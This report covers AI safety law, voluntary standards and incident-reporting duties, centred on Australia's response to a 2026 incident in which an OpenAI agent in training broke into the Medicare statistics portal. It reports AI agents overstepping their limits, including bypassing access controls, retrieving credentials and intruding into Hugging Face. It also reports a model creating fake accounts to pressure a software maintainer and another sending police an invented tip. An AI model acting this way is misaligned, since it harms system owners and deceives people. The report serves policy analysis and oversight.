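# National AI safety statutes, voluntary standards and mandatory incident disclosure

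## Statutes, voluntary standards and incident reports: the basic concepts

Governments have three main legal instruments for getting companies to develop artificial intelligence safely. A dedicated AI safety statute is a law that a legislature passes specifically to make the development or use of AI safer, with duties that a public authority can enforce. A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that no one is legally required to follow unless another legal act makes it binding. A mandatory disclosure rule requires a company to tell someone, usually a regulator, when something has gone wrong. Governments often combine these instruments. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a statute that contains reporting duties and leaves much of its technical detail to standards.

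Many of the newer rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that train them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its abilities during training, including dangerous ones such as skill at breaking into computers, and that every product built on the model inherits them. A rule that covers only finished products therefore applies after the model has already acquired any dangerous abilities.

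### One company under three instruments

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a frontier model and tests it as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. One night the agent guesses a password, enters the maintenance system of a water utility that has nothing to do with the test, and reads the pump settings but changes nothing. Engineers notice in the morning and shut the agent down.

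A dedicated statute, if it covers Larkfield, would let a regulator ask whether the company had assessed the risk, whether it had followed its own safety framework (its written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks), and whether it deserves a fine. A voluntary standard might recommend testing agents on a network cut off from the internet, but the standard by itself carries no legal penalty, whether Larkfield adopted it or ignored it. A disclosure rule would require Larkfield to report the night's events by a certain time if they fit the rule's description of a reportable event, whether or not the company had been careless.

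In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, described agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

### What a statute has to specify

A legislature that writes an AI safety law has to settle at least the following:

- Whom the law covers. The text can describe a class of models in words, set a numerical threshold, name particular uses, or let an authority designate models one by one. It also has to say whether a duty attaches to the model, which puts it on the developer, or to a system built on the model, which can put it on the company that uses it.
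- What those companies must do, for example assess severe risks before release or publish a safety framework.
- Who writes the technical detail: the legislature, a regulator or a standards body.
- Who checks compliance: the company itself, an independent auditor or the state.
- Which incidents the company must report.
- Which regulator is in charge, and whether it can demand documents, inspect a model or order a company to withdraw it.
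- What penalties apply.
- How the authorities can update the law, and how it fits with privacy, cybersecurity and product law. In a federation this includes pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

Statutes tend to contain little technical detail. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) uses fairness as an example to show what else has to happen before anyone can apply the law. A government requires AI systems to be fair. A standards organisation then has to define fairness and set out a procedure for assessing it. Researchers and industry build the tools and metrics for the assessment, and auditors certify the result. The legislature controls only the first step, and if the later steps are missing, a company can have a legal duty that nobody knows how to test.

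Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions calling for safety testing set no threshold, specify no benchmark and don't describe what failing would look like. They also found that companies usually assess themselves, and that governments have set up evaluation institutes without giving them power over the developers whose models they test. Of the evaluation bodies they mapped, only the EU's AI Office had such power.

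### Thresholds that count computation

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. Engineers often call these operations FLOPs (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take a little under four months to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

Lawmakers like to use training compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. They also don't have to define "dangerous" first. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26, ten times higher.

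Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, though, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models, and said it had already left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026, the company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models.

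David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a cutoff of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller firms, which can absorb them less easily than the big laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. Most of the 2026 Claude models are within a factor of ten of the cutoff. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its figures may not be typical, but outsiders cannot tell because most laboratories keep theirs secret. The objection is also somewhat weaker if the rule covers only large developers, in which case much depends on how the rule defines "large".

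One could measure the model instead. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

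### How a standard is made, and how it comes to bind

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a standard begins as a proposal, and national standards bodies vote on whether to take it up. Experts write a working draft, the responsible committee comments on a committee draft, and then all national members comment and vote on a "draft international standard". A final draft may go to one more vote before publication. A company that follows a "draft standard" may therefore be following a text that will still change a good deal. The process usually takes about three years, and members review each standard at least every five years. The European Commission starts the process for a harmonised standard by asking the European standards bodies to write one, and at the end decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

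A standard does not become legally binding just by being published. The most direct way to make it binding is for a statute to cite it and require companies to follow it. If the statute cites a dated edition, later revisions are not binding until someone amends the reference. If it cites whichever edition is current, the standards body can in effect change the law by revising the standard.

A presumption of compliance has a milder effect. A company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law, and a regulator who disagrees must show why. The company may choose another method, but must then demonstrate that it meets the legal requirement. Codes of practice, which companies may sign, explain how to meet a legal duty. Schwab and colleagues stress that these codes do not carry a presumption of compliance under the AI Act. A developer can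 rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but is in a weaker position than it would be with the presumption.

Governments can also write standards into purchasing terms. Japan's 2026 guideline on generative AI in government requires conformity assessment and testing through procurement check sheets. The guideline binds only companies that want to sell to the state.

Supervisors' expectations can also put pressure on companies without creating a statutory duty. For example, a bank that disregards a financial regulator's non-binding guidance can expect questions at its next supervisory contact. This pressure comes more from the bank's relationship with the regulator than from the wording of the guidance. Schwab and colleagues interviewed a Japanese expert who said that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

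Finally, a standard may matter in court after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful companies do, though it is seldom conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though most of the industry did without them.

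### Two kinds of breach, and who hears about them

In this field, "breach" can mean either an incident, such as an intrusion into a computer system, or a failure to comply with a rule. Larkfield's agent caused an incident when it entered the utility's network. If the company had also run the test in a way that its safety framework forbade, that would have been non-compliance, even if the agent had behaved perfectly. A company can also follow every rule and still have an incident. If the law requires the company to report that incident and it fails to, the failure to report is non-compliance.

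"Disclosure" could mean that Larkfield has to tell the regulator, the water utility or the public, and a duty to tell one of them doesn't imply a duty to tell the others. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to notify the data-protection authority of a personal data breach, and also the people affected if the risk to them is high. AI laws mostly require disclosure only to authorities. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), companies covered by the EU's act report to national authorities or to the AI Office, neither of which has a mandate to publish what it receives, and the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure. The criteria for national systems in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treat the legal duty to report separately from arrangements for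 sharing information or notifying the public, and from published records of incidents that authorities have handled.

Published totals would still need careful interpretation. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, a rising count can mean that AI systems have become more harmful, that more people use them, or that companies and journalists report a larger share of incidents.

### The four elements of a reporting duty

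Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements and argue that nobody can enforce it in practice if one is missing.

| Element | What it settles | If the law leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Who must receive the report | The company has nowhere to send it |
| Trigger | What event starts the duty | The company can say that this event did not count |
| Period | How fast the report must arrive | The company is never late |
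| Consequence | What follows if no report arrives | Silence costs nothing |

The GDPR has all four elements: a named authority, a triggering event (a personal data breach), a seventy-two-hour deadline, and fines. The test is perhaps a little strict in requiring a fixed period. Courts do interpret phrases such as "without undue delay", and a company that withheld a report for a year would struggle to defend itself. But a regulator would have to argue each case, and it would have little basis for calling a report late in the first days after an incident, when a report is most useful.

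The trigger, which defines the incidents that must be reported, is the hardest part of a reporting rule to draft. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds problems with both vague triggers and very high ones. "Serious harm to a person's health" requires a measure of seriousness that developers do not have. A trigger of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, is clear but misses a cyber breach that affects ten thousand users. The paper favours the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial-sector law that uses several moderate thresholds: more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states affected, and losses above €100,000. Financial firms must also count related incidents with the same root cause together, so a series of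 small failures can become reportable.

Some countries avoid drafting a new duty and send AI incidents through a borrowed channel, a reporting route built for another purpose such as cybersecurity or finance. The regulator already has powers over the companies, and everyone knows the route. But the channel also keeps its original trigger, the event that obliges a company to report. Larkfield's agent took no personal data, interrupted no service and moved no money, so a channel built around those events might never oblige the company to report. Drafters can fix this by writing AI into the trigger, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority does when it tells financial bodies to file a report if suspicion arises through the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

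### What counts as an AI incident

The usual point of reference is a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

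- injury or other damage to the health of one or more people;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event an AI hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm but did not. Larkfield's agent hurt nobody and stopped no pump, so what it did that night at the water utility was most likely a hazard. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards its rules should address.

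Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has occurred, while California's "critical safety incident" also includes one kind of deception by a model, even if the deception hurt no one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats the place of near misses as unresolved.

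The argument for including them comes largely from older fields. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think AI needs something similar where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model but never learn what the thief did with it.

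Near misses, however, are hard to define. Sidhu and colleagues ask where a realised incident ends and a near miss begins, and they note that monitoring systems already produce more alerts than staff can easily check. A broad duty to report near misses could overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports, while a narrow one leaves the judgment to the developer, which holds the evidence and has reasons to consider an event minor. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the jurisdictions they mapped.

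Gomez and colleagues tested a middle course on ten cases. Their framework has a separate step for near misses, and it caught an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The exposure had done modest harm but could have done severe harm if someone had exploited it. But the framework discarded an alleged ricin plot that they themselves label a near miss, so a separate step doesn't guarantee that near misses will be caught. They also propose a short list of events that would require immediate escalation whether or not anyone has been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of developer control. Whether Larkfield's case met the last criterion would depend on how a legislature worded it, because the agent clearly exceeded its limits but the engineers could stop it once they noticed.

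## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, and how it was disclosed

In June 2026, during training at OpenAI, an experimental agent got into an Australian government web portal, much as Larkfield's agent got into the water utility. The portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, provides figures about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare and the portal, learned of the intrusion from an email that OpenAI sent 83 days later.

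OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such questions train a model to find and interpret published information. OpenAI did not plan to release the model, which was internal and lacked the full safeguards of its public products. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it took actions that OpenAI says it had not authorised.

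### From the intrusion to the announcement

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States, which is why accounts differ on the date): the agent failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then bypassed restrictions on the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
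- July: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company began going back over earlier training and testing runs.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team had an internal record of the Medicare intrusion.
- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, using an address where members of the public can send cybersecurity tip-offs.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: staff found the email during a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
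- 14 September: after a weekend, the agency's cybersecurity team began checking whether the reported weakness was real.
- 15 September: the team confirmed it. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, the same day.
- 19 September: nine days after the email, the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute.
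- The week of 21 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York for the UN General Assembly, told reporters about the breach.
- 28 September: OpenAI published an apology.

For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 more days without telling the agency. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the second delay to three days, but it would not have shortened the first, because the deadline would run only from discovery.

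OpenAI's choice of inbox is hard to explain by a lack of government contacts. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). The company's security team had recorded the incident about three weeks earlier.

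The wording of the email probably didn't help either. OpenAI told the agency about a "security vulnerability", which is how an outside researcher would report a flaw that someone might exploit, and the agency's staff handled it as "a potential vulnerability". In fact, OpenAI's own model had already exploited the flaw. OpenAI did say in the body of the email that its model had read internal files, and it offered a briefing. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried the company would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

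### What the agents reached

OpenAI's review found activity on the websites of four Australian agencies. The table combines the company's description, which Gibson reproduces, with the notification dates from Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

| Agency | What OpenAI says its models did | What OpenAI says they did not access | Date OpenAI told the agency |
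|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Ran commands; retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; wrote files | Individual patient or client records | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | Medical records or identifiable survey responses | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Retrieved application settings, job logs and website metadata | Crime records of individuals | 18 September |
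| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to have been public; tried and failed to bypass access controls | Medical records | 24 September |

The Medicare entry contradicts OpenAI's first notice. In that notice, emailed on 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". In the entry, eighteen days later, it listed credentials among what its model had retrieved. Early reports of intrusions are often wrong in some detail, but an agency needs to hear about stolen credentials at once because someone can use them to get back in.

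Albanese has described the incident as minor for personal privacy. He said on 10 November that the government believed no personal information had been accessed and that an investigation was continuing, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's reading of its own logs. In the week before a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company disclosed another incident outside the four agencies, involving the New South Wales national parks service.

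### The reporting duties that existed

Australia already had several laws requiring organisations to report cyber incidents, but as written, none seems to have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Medicare portal incident.

Under the notifiable data breaches scheme in the Privacy Act 1988, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the Information Commissioner and the people affected if someone gains unauthorised access to the information and serious harm is likely. It has up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach. If the agent took only aggregate statistics and technical files, the scheme did not require notification. If it had taken patient records, the duty to notify would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the records, but Services Australia could not have reported a breach it didn't know about.

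The reporting duty in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 applies whether or not personal data is involved. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident to the Australian Signals Directorate within 12 hours if it significantly affects the asset's availability, and within 72 hours if it has a lesser effect, including on the confidentiality of stored information. An intruder reading internal files could fall under the 72-hour rule. But this duty also falls on the system's operator, and the Act generally excludes assets owned by the Commonwealth government.

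Since May 2025, the Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses above a turnover threshold to report ransomware payments within 72 hours. Nobody demanded a ransom in this case, so there was no payment to report.

All three laws put the duty to report on the victim or on the organisation that runs the system. That made sense when intruders were criminals and foreign intelligence services, who would not report themselves. In the Medicare case, the intruder was an AI agent developed by OpenAI, a known company that had logs of the whole episode, but none of the laws required OpenAI to report it. Albanese asked a task force led by his department to find out whether the breach had broken any law. In November, the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

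### The government's rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran a "rapid review" with Services Australia, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, so some of these bodies were reviewing their own conduct. On 10 November the government published the review's eighteen recommendations and accepted all of them.

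PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says OpenAI's "initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate". It calls the company's engagement since then constructive, and says the government should demand major improvements in how AI companies report incidents.

The review is milder in tone about the government's own handling, though it describes a real failure. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber activity, but these were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Because nobody was sure whether the incident was new, or how new, nobody considered early on what it meant for policy and regulation across government. The review recommends better information sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. It also recommends that agencies retire old technology and keep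 fewer systems reachable from the internet.

The tabled emails are consistent with this. Services Australia's technicians took about as long to validate the flaw as one might expect for an ordinary vulnerability report, and they told the Signals Directorate the day they confirmed it. The news took four more days to reach anyone who worked on AI. Having an incident response plan was evidently not enough. In a 2024 audit by ANAO, the national audit office, 82 percent of the central government entities assessed said they had one, and Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations.

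Three of the rapid review's recommendations concern disclosure and liability, and all three are tentatively worded. Under recommendation 3, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which might cover, for example, "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour roughly means a model acting against the intentions of its developer or user. It would be a very broad trigger for reporting, since it does not require harm or even an intrusion. The recommendation does not specify a deadline, who would receive the reports, or what would happen to a company that did not report.

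Recommendation 4 is that the government "explore options to support timely reporting" of AI incidents and near misses. It suggests protecting companies that come forward, in a way "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Those protections cover what a company voluntarily tells the Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a cyber incident, and generally stop regulators from using the information against the company in civil enforcement. Such protection may matter more for near misses than a mandatory rule, because a company that alone knows about an event that hurt nobody is unlikely to be caught for keeping quiet, and fear of liability gives it a good reason to do so.

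Recommendation 8, by contrast, is that the Attorney-General's Department consider options for reforming the criminal law, including penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a standalone "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken "reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australian law has had an offence of this type for foreign bribery since 2024. The offence is attractive because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. The ordinary offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says it did not intend any such access. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said a company should never be able to argue that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded".

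Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to face criminal liability, arguing that the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. That's a fair point about fines, but the threat of prosecution could also make lawyers more cautious about giving the kind of early, incomplete notice Australia wanted in August. If the government pursues both recommendations, companies' willingness to report early will depend largely on whether the protections for reporting extend to criminal cases.

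None of this is law yet. EconoTimes notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Albanese went further than the review on the day he published its recommendations, announcing mandatory reporting of AI security breaches as one of six obligations in legislation planned for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

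### OpenAI's apology and its position on reporting

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response, and called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident". It promised that a task force of local experts from outside the company would propose better rules for reporting such cases by the end of the year.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes him as saying the company had learnt that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, and that it was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere.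 Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) also reports his support for a mandatory framework. This is support in principle, and it commits OpenAI to little until someone proposes a reporting deadline and a definition of what must be reported.

### How other incidents of 2026 came to light

The Medicare breach was one of several that year in which AI agents got into real systems while being tested. AI companies and a government tester supplied most of the public information about how each breach became public, but that information is uneven.

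The Hugging Face intrusion is the best known of these incidents. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a combination of OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype, that exploited many previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI published an account of the intrusion on its website. The intrusion also led the company to review its logs, and without that review it might never have found the Australian incidents.

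Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and *The Indian Express* reported the Google case in September.

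The UK AI Security Institute's case differs because the tester was a government body. During the institute's tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published an account in July and a longer study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. It says no harm resulted. A reporting duty that covers only developers would not capture an incident like this unless the tester passed the details on.

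No AI law appears to have prompted any of these public disclosures. The companies made them voluntarily and chose the timing. They may also have reported some of the incidents confidentially to a regulator, since the European and American rules do not require publication.

Anthropic's record shows that a company's stated intention to report quickly is little assurance that it will. At the Sydney hearing, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. Police there called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Orr may well have meant days from discovery,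 in which case the delay need not contradict his statement.

Finding incidents is expensive as well as slow. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day. A reporting duty that starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident would not cover incidents the company misses because it does not look for them, so a law would probably need to require monitoring too. Monitoring would still leave gaps. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Orr could not say whether customers had used Claude against those systems, because the company has a "zero data retention" policy.

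## Australia: from a voluntary standard to a planned statute

When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June 2026, Australia had no dedicated AI safety statute. Companies could follow voluntary practices, and the government's policy, then about six months old, was to deal with AI through existing law. The government had consulted on a statute in 2024 and shelved it in 2025. In July 2026, before it knew about the breach, it announced that it would legislate, and in November it listed six duties for frontier developers. As of early December 2026, it has not introduced a bill.

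### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

The federal industry department and its National AI Centre published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024. It consisted of ten practices, which the department called guardrails. A company that followed them would:

1. set up an accountability process and publish it;
2. run a continuing process to identify and reduce risks;
3. secure its AI systems and keep track of the quality and origin of its data;
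4. test models and systems before use and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that a person can step in and control the system;
6. tell users when AI makes a decision, talks to them or generates content;
7. give people a way to challenge what a system does to them;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders could use to check its compliance;
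10. consult the people with a stake in the system, paying attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

None of the standard's ten guardrails covered reporting incidents to a government agency. The department wrote the first edition mainly for companies that use AI systems and planned fuller guidance for developers later, so that edition contained little for laboratories training frontier models.

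The standard created no legal duties, and no regulator checked whether anyone followed it. It could still have indirect legal effects. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might breach the ban on misleading conduct in the Australian Consumer Law, and a customer could write the guardrails into a contract with a supplier.

The *Responsible AI Index 2024*, a survey of 413 executives by the research firm Fifth Quadrant for the National AI Centre, is the best-known source of figures on companies' AI practices. About 78 percent of respondents believed their organisations were using AI safely and responsibly, but the practices they reported supported this belief in only 29 percent of cases. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices surveyed. The government published the results on the same day as the standard, so they can serve as a baseline but not as evidence of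 the standard's effect. They do suggest that a company's opinion of its own compliance is not a reliable substitute for checking its practices.

The voluntary standard lasted about a year. On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre released its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which "effectively replaces" the standard, according to *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison. The new guidance is also voluntary and has six practices for developers and users of AI: decide who is accountable, understand the system's impacts, manage its risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. MinterEllison expects the guidance to become a reference point for industry, which could give it some weight in negligence cases.

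### The proposal for mandatory guardrails

On the day it published the voluntary standard, the department released a proposals paper on making guardrails compulsory in high-risk settings. The first nine of the ten guardrails were almost the same in both documents. For the tenth, the department replaced consultation with a conformity assessment, in which a company would have to show and certify that it met the other nine. The eighth guardrail included limited incident reporting. A company using a system would tell its developer about adverse incidents and significant failures. These reports would have helped the developer fix the model, but they might not have reached a regulator.

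The department proposed to treat a use of AI as "high-risk" if it threatened people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or society more widely, depending on how severe and widespread the harm could be. This would probably have covered software that screens job applicants but not spam filters. The department also suggested counting all general-purpose models as high-risk and applying the guardrails to them, because nobody can foresee every use of them. It did not propose a compute threshold.

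It then put forward three ways of turning the guardrails into law:

- Parliament could amend existing laws sector by sector, for example those on medical devices, privacy and consumer protection.
- It could pass a framework act with common definitions and guardrails, which existing regulators would enforce under their own amended laws.
- It could pass a separate AI act that applied across the economy, probably with its own regulator.

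A Senate committee that had been studying AI since March 2024 favoured a separate act. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* quotes its main recommendation, "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI". The committee wanted the legislation to include an open-ended list of such uses.

Much of the disagreement about a separate act is about who can prevent a harm. Existing law mostly applies to the organisation that uses a system. If a bank unlawfully refuses a loan, it is liable whether a clerk or a model made the decision. But the bank cannot inspect how a developer trained the model it bought, and the developer may have no legal duty to the borrower. A separate act could impose duties on the developer that apply before anyone is harmed. It would also give regulators a shared definition of AI, so that each would not have to write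 its own.

Opponents answer that most of the harms people worry about are already illegal, so a separate act would add a second set of compliance requirements without outlawing much more conduct. They also expect definitions of AI to become outdated. The committee's Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, from the conservative opposition, did not reject rules altogether. In their *Dissenting report*, they wanted policy to protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without giving up the economic opportunities of AI.

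The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the fullest case against a separate act. In August 2025 it asked the government to pause the mandatory guardrails and first check existing law for gaps. Its final inquiry report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, recommends using existing laws and regulators to minimise harms, with technology-specific rules "only as a last resort". The commission thinks AI is likely to raise labour productivity by about 4.3 percent over a decade, though with considerable uncertainty, and warns that badly designed regulation could slow adoption.

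The productivity figure estimates what AI may be worth to the economy, not what the ten guardrails would cost. A rule that delayed adoption by a few weeks would reduce that benefit very little. The commission's legal argument is stronger, at least for harms that a bank, employer or hospital causes by using AI, because a regulator already supervises most of these organisations. It is weaker for harms that start during training, when a model has no users and the developer has not yet sold anything.

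### Why the National AI Plan relied on existing law

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and stopped work on the mandatory guardrails before anyone had introduced a bill for them. Johnson (2025), reporting for a Canberra news site, wrote that Labor had "dumped" the guardrails and given business what it wanted, while partly accommodating union demands that workers be central to the rollout of AI.

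In the plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the government said it wanted proportionate and targeted protections, certainty for business, and the ability to respond quickly as new harms appeared. Every organisation that develops or uses AI would be responsible for identifying and dealing with harms. The government would apply existing legislation where it worked and "introduce targeted laws where needed". It also committed just under A$30 million to an AI Safety Institute.

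The Australian Government (2026) was still defending this approach on 1 April 2026, when it tabled its reply to the Senate committee's November 2024 report. It opens the reply by comparing AI with other general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The comparison does little to support the case against a separate act, because Australian states have dedicated electrical safety acts, including Victoria's, which dates from 1998.

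Parliament also updated existing law, amending the Privacy Act in 2024 so that, from 10 December 2026, organisations must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in certain automated decisions. That duty is enacted and about to come into force, so it is further along than anything the government has announced for frontier developers, but it does not help against an agent that breaks into a statistics portal.

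The Medicare incident showed the policy's weak point, which is that existing cyber laws require the victim or the operator to report, and OpenAI was neither. Parliament could fix that without a separate AI act by amending the Cyber Security Act 2024 to require any company whose software enters someone else's system to tell the owner. The incident is good evidence of a gap in reporting law, but much weaker evidence that Australia needs rules on model evaluations or published safety frameworks. Those rules have to be justified by the more general argument that only developers can control what happens in training.

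### The change of course in July 2026

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026 that the government would write a set of "Australian Standards for AI" into law. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that a newly founded Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and that the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027. White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, a law firm briefing, calls the plan a significant shift after voluntary instruments in 2019, 2024 and 2025.

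The name is confusing, because these standards would be statutory requirements, and a company that ignored them would be breaking the law.

The July standards also covered much more than safety. Albanese talked about the energy use of data centres, compensation for creative workers, and the danger of "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". In the Prime Minister's official release, *AI in Australia's interests*, industry minister Tim Ayres said the standards would ensure that AI investments were on Australia's terms. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists defence, disinformation and copyright among the speech's other subjects.

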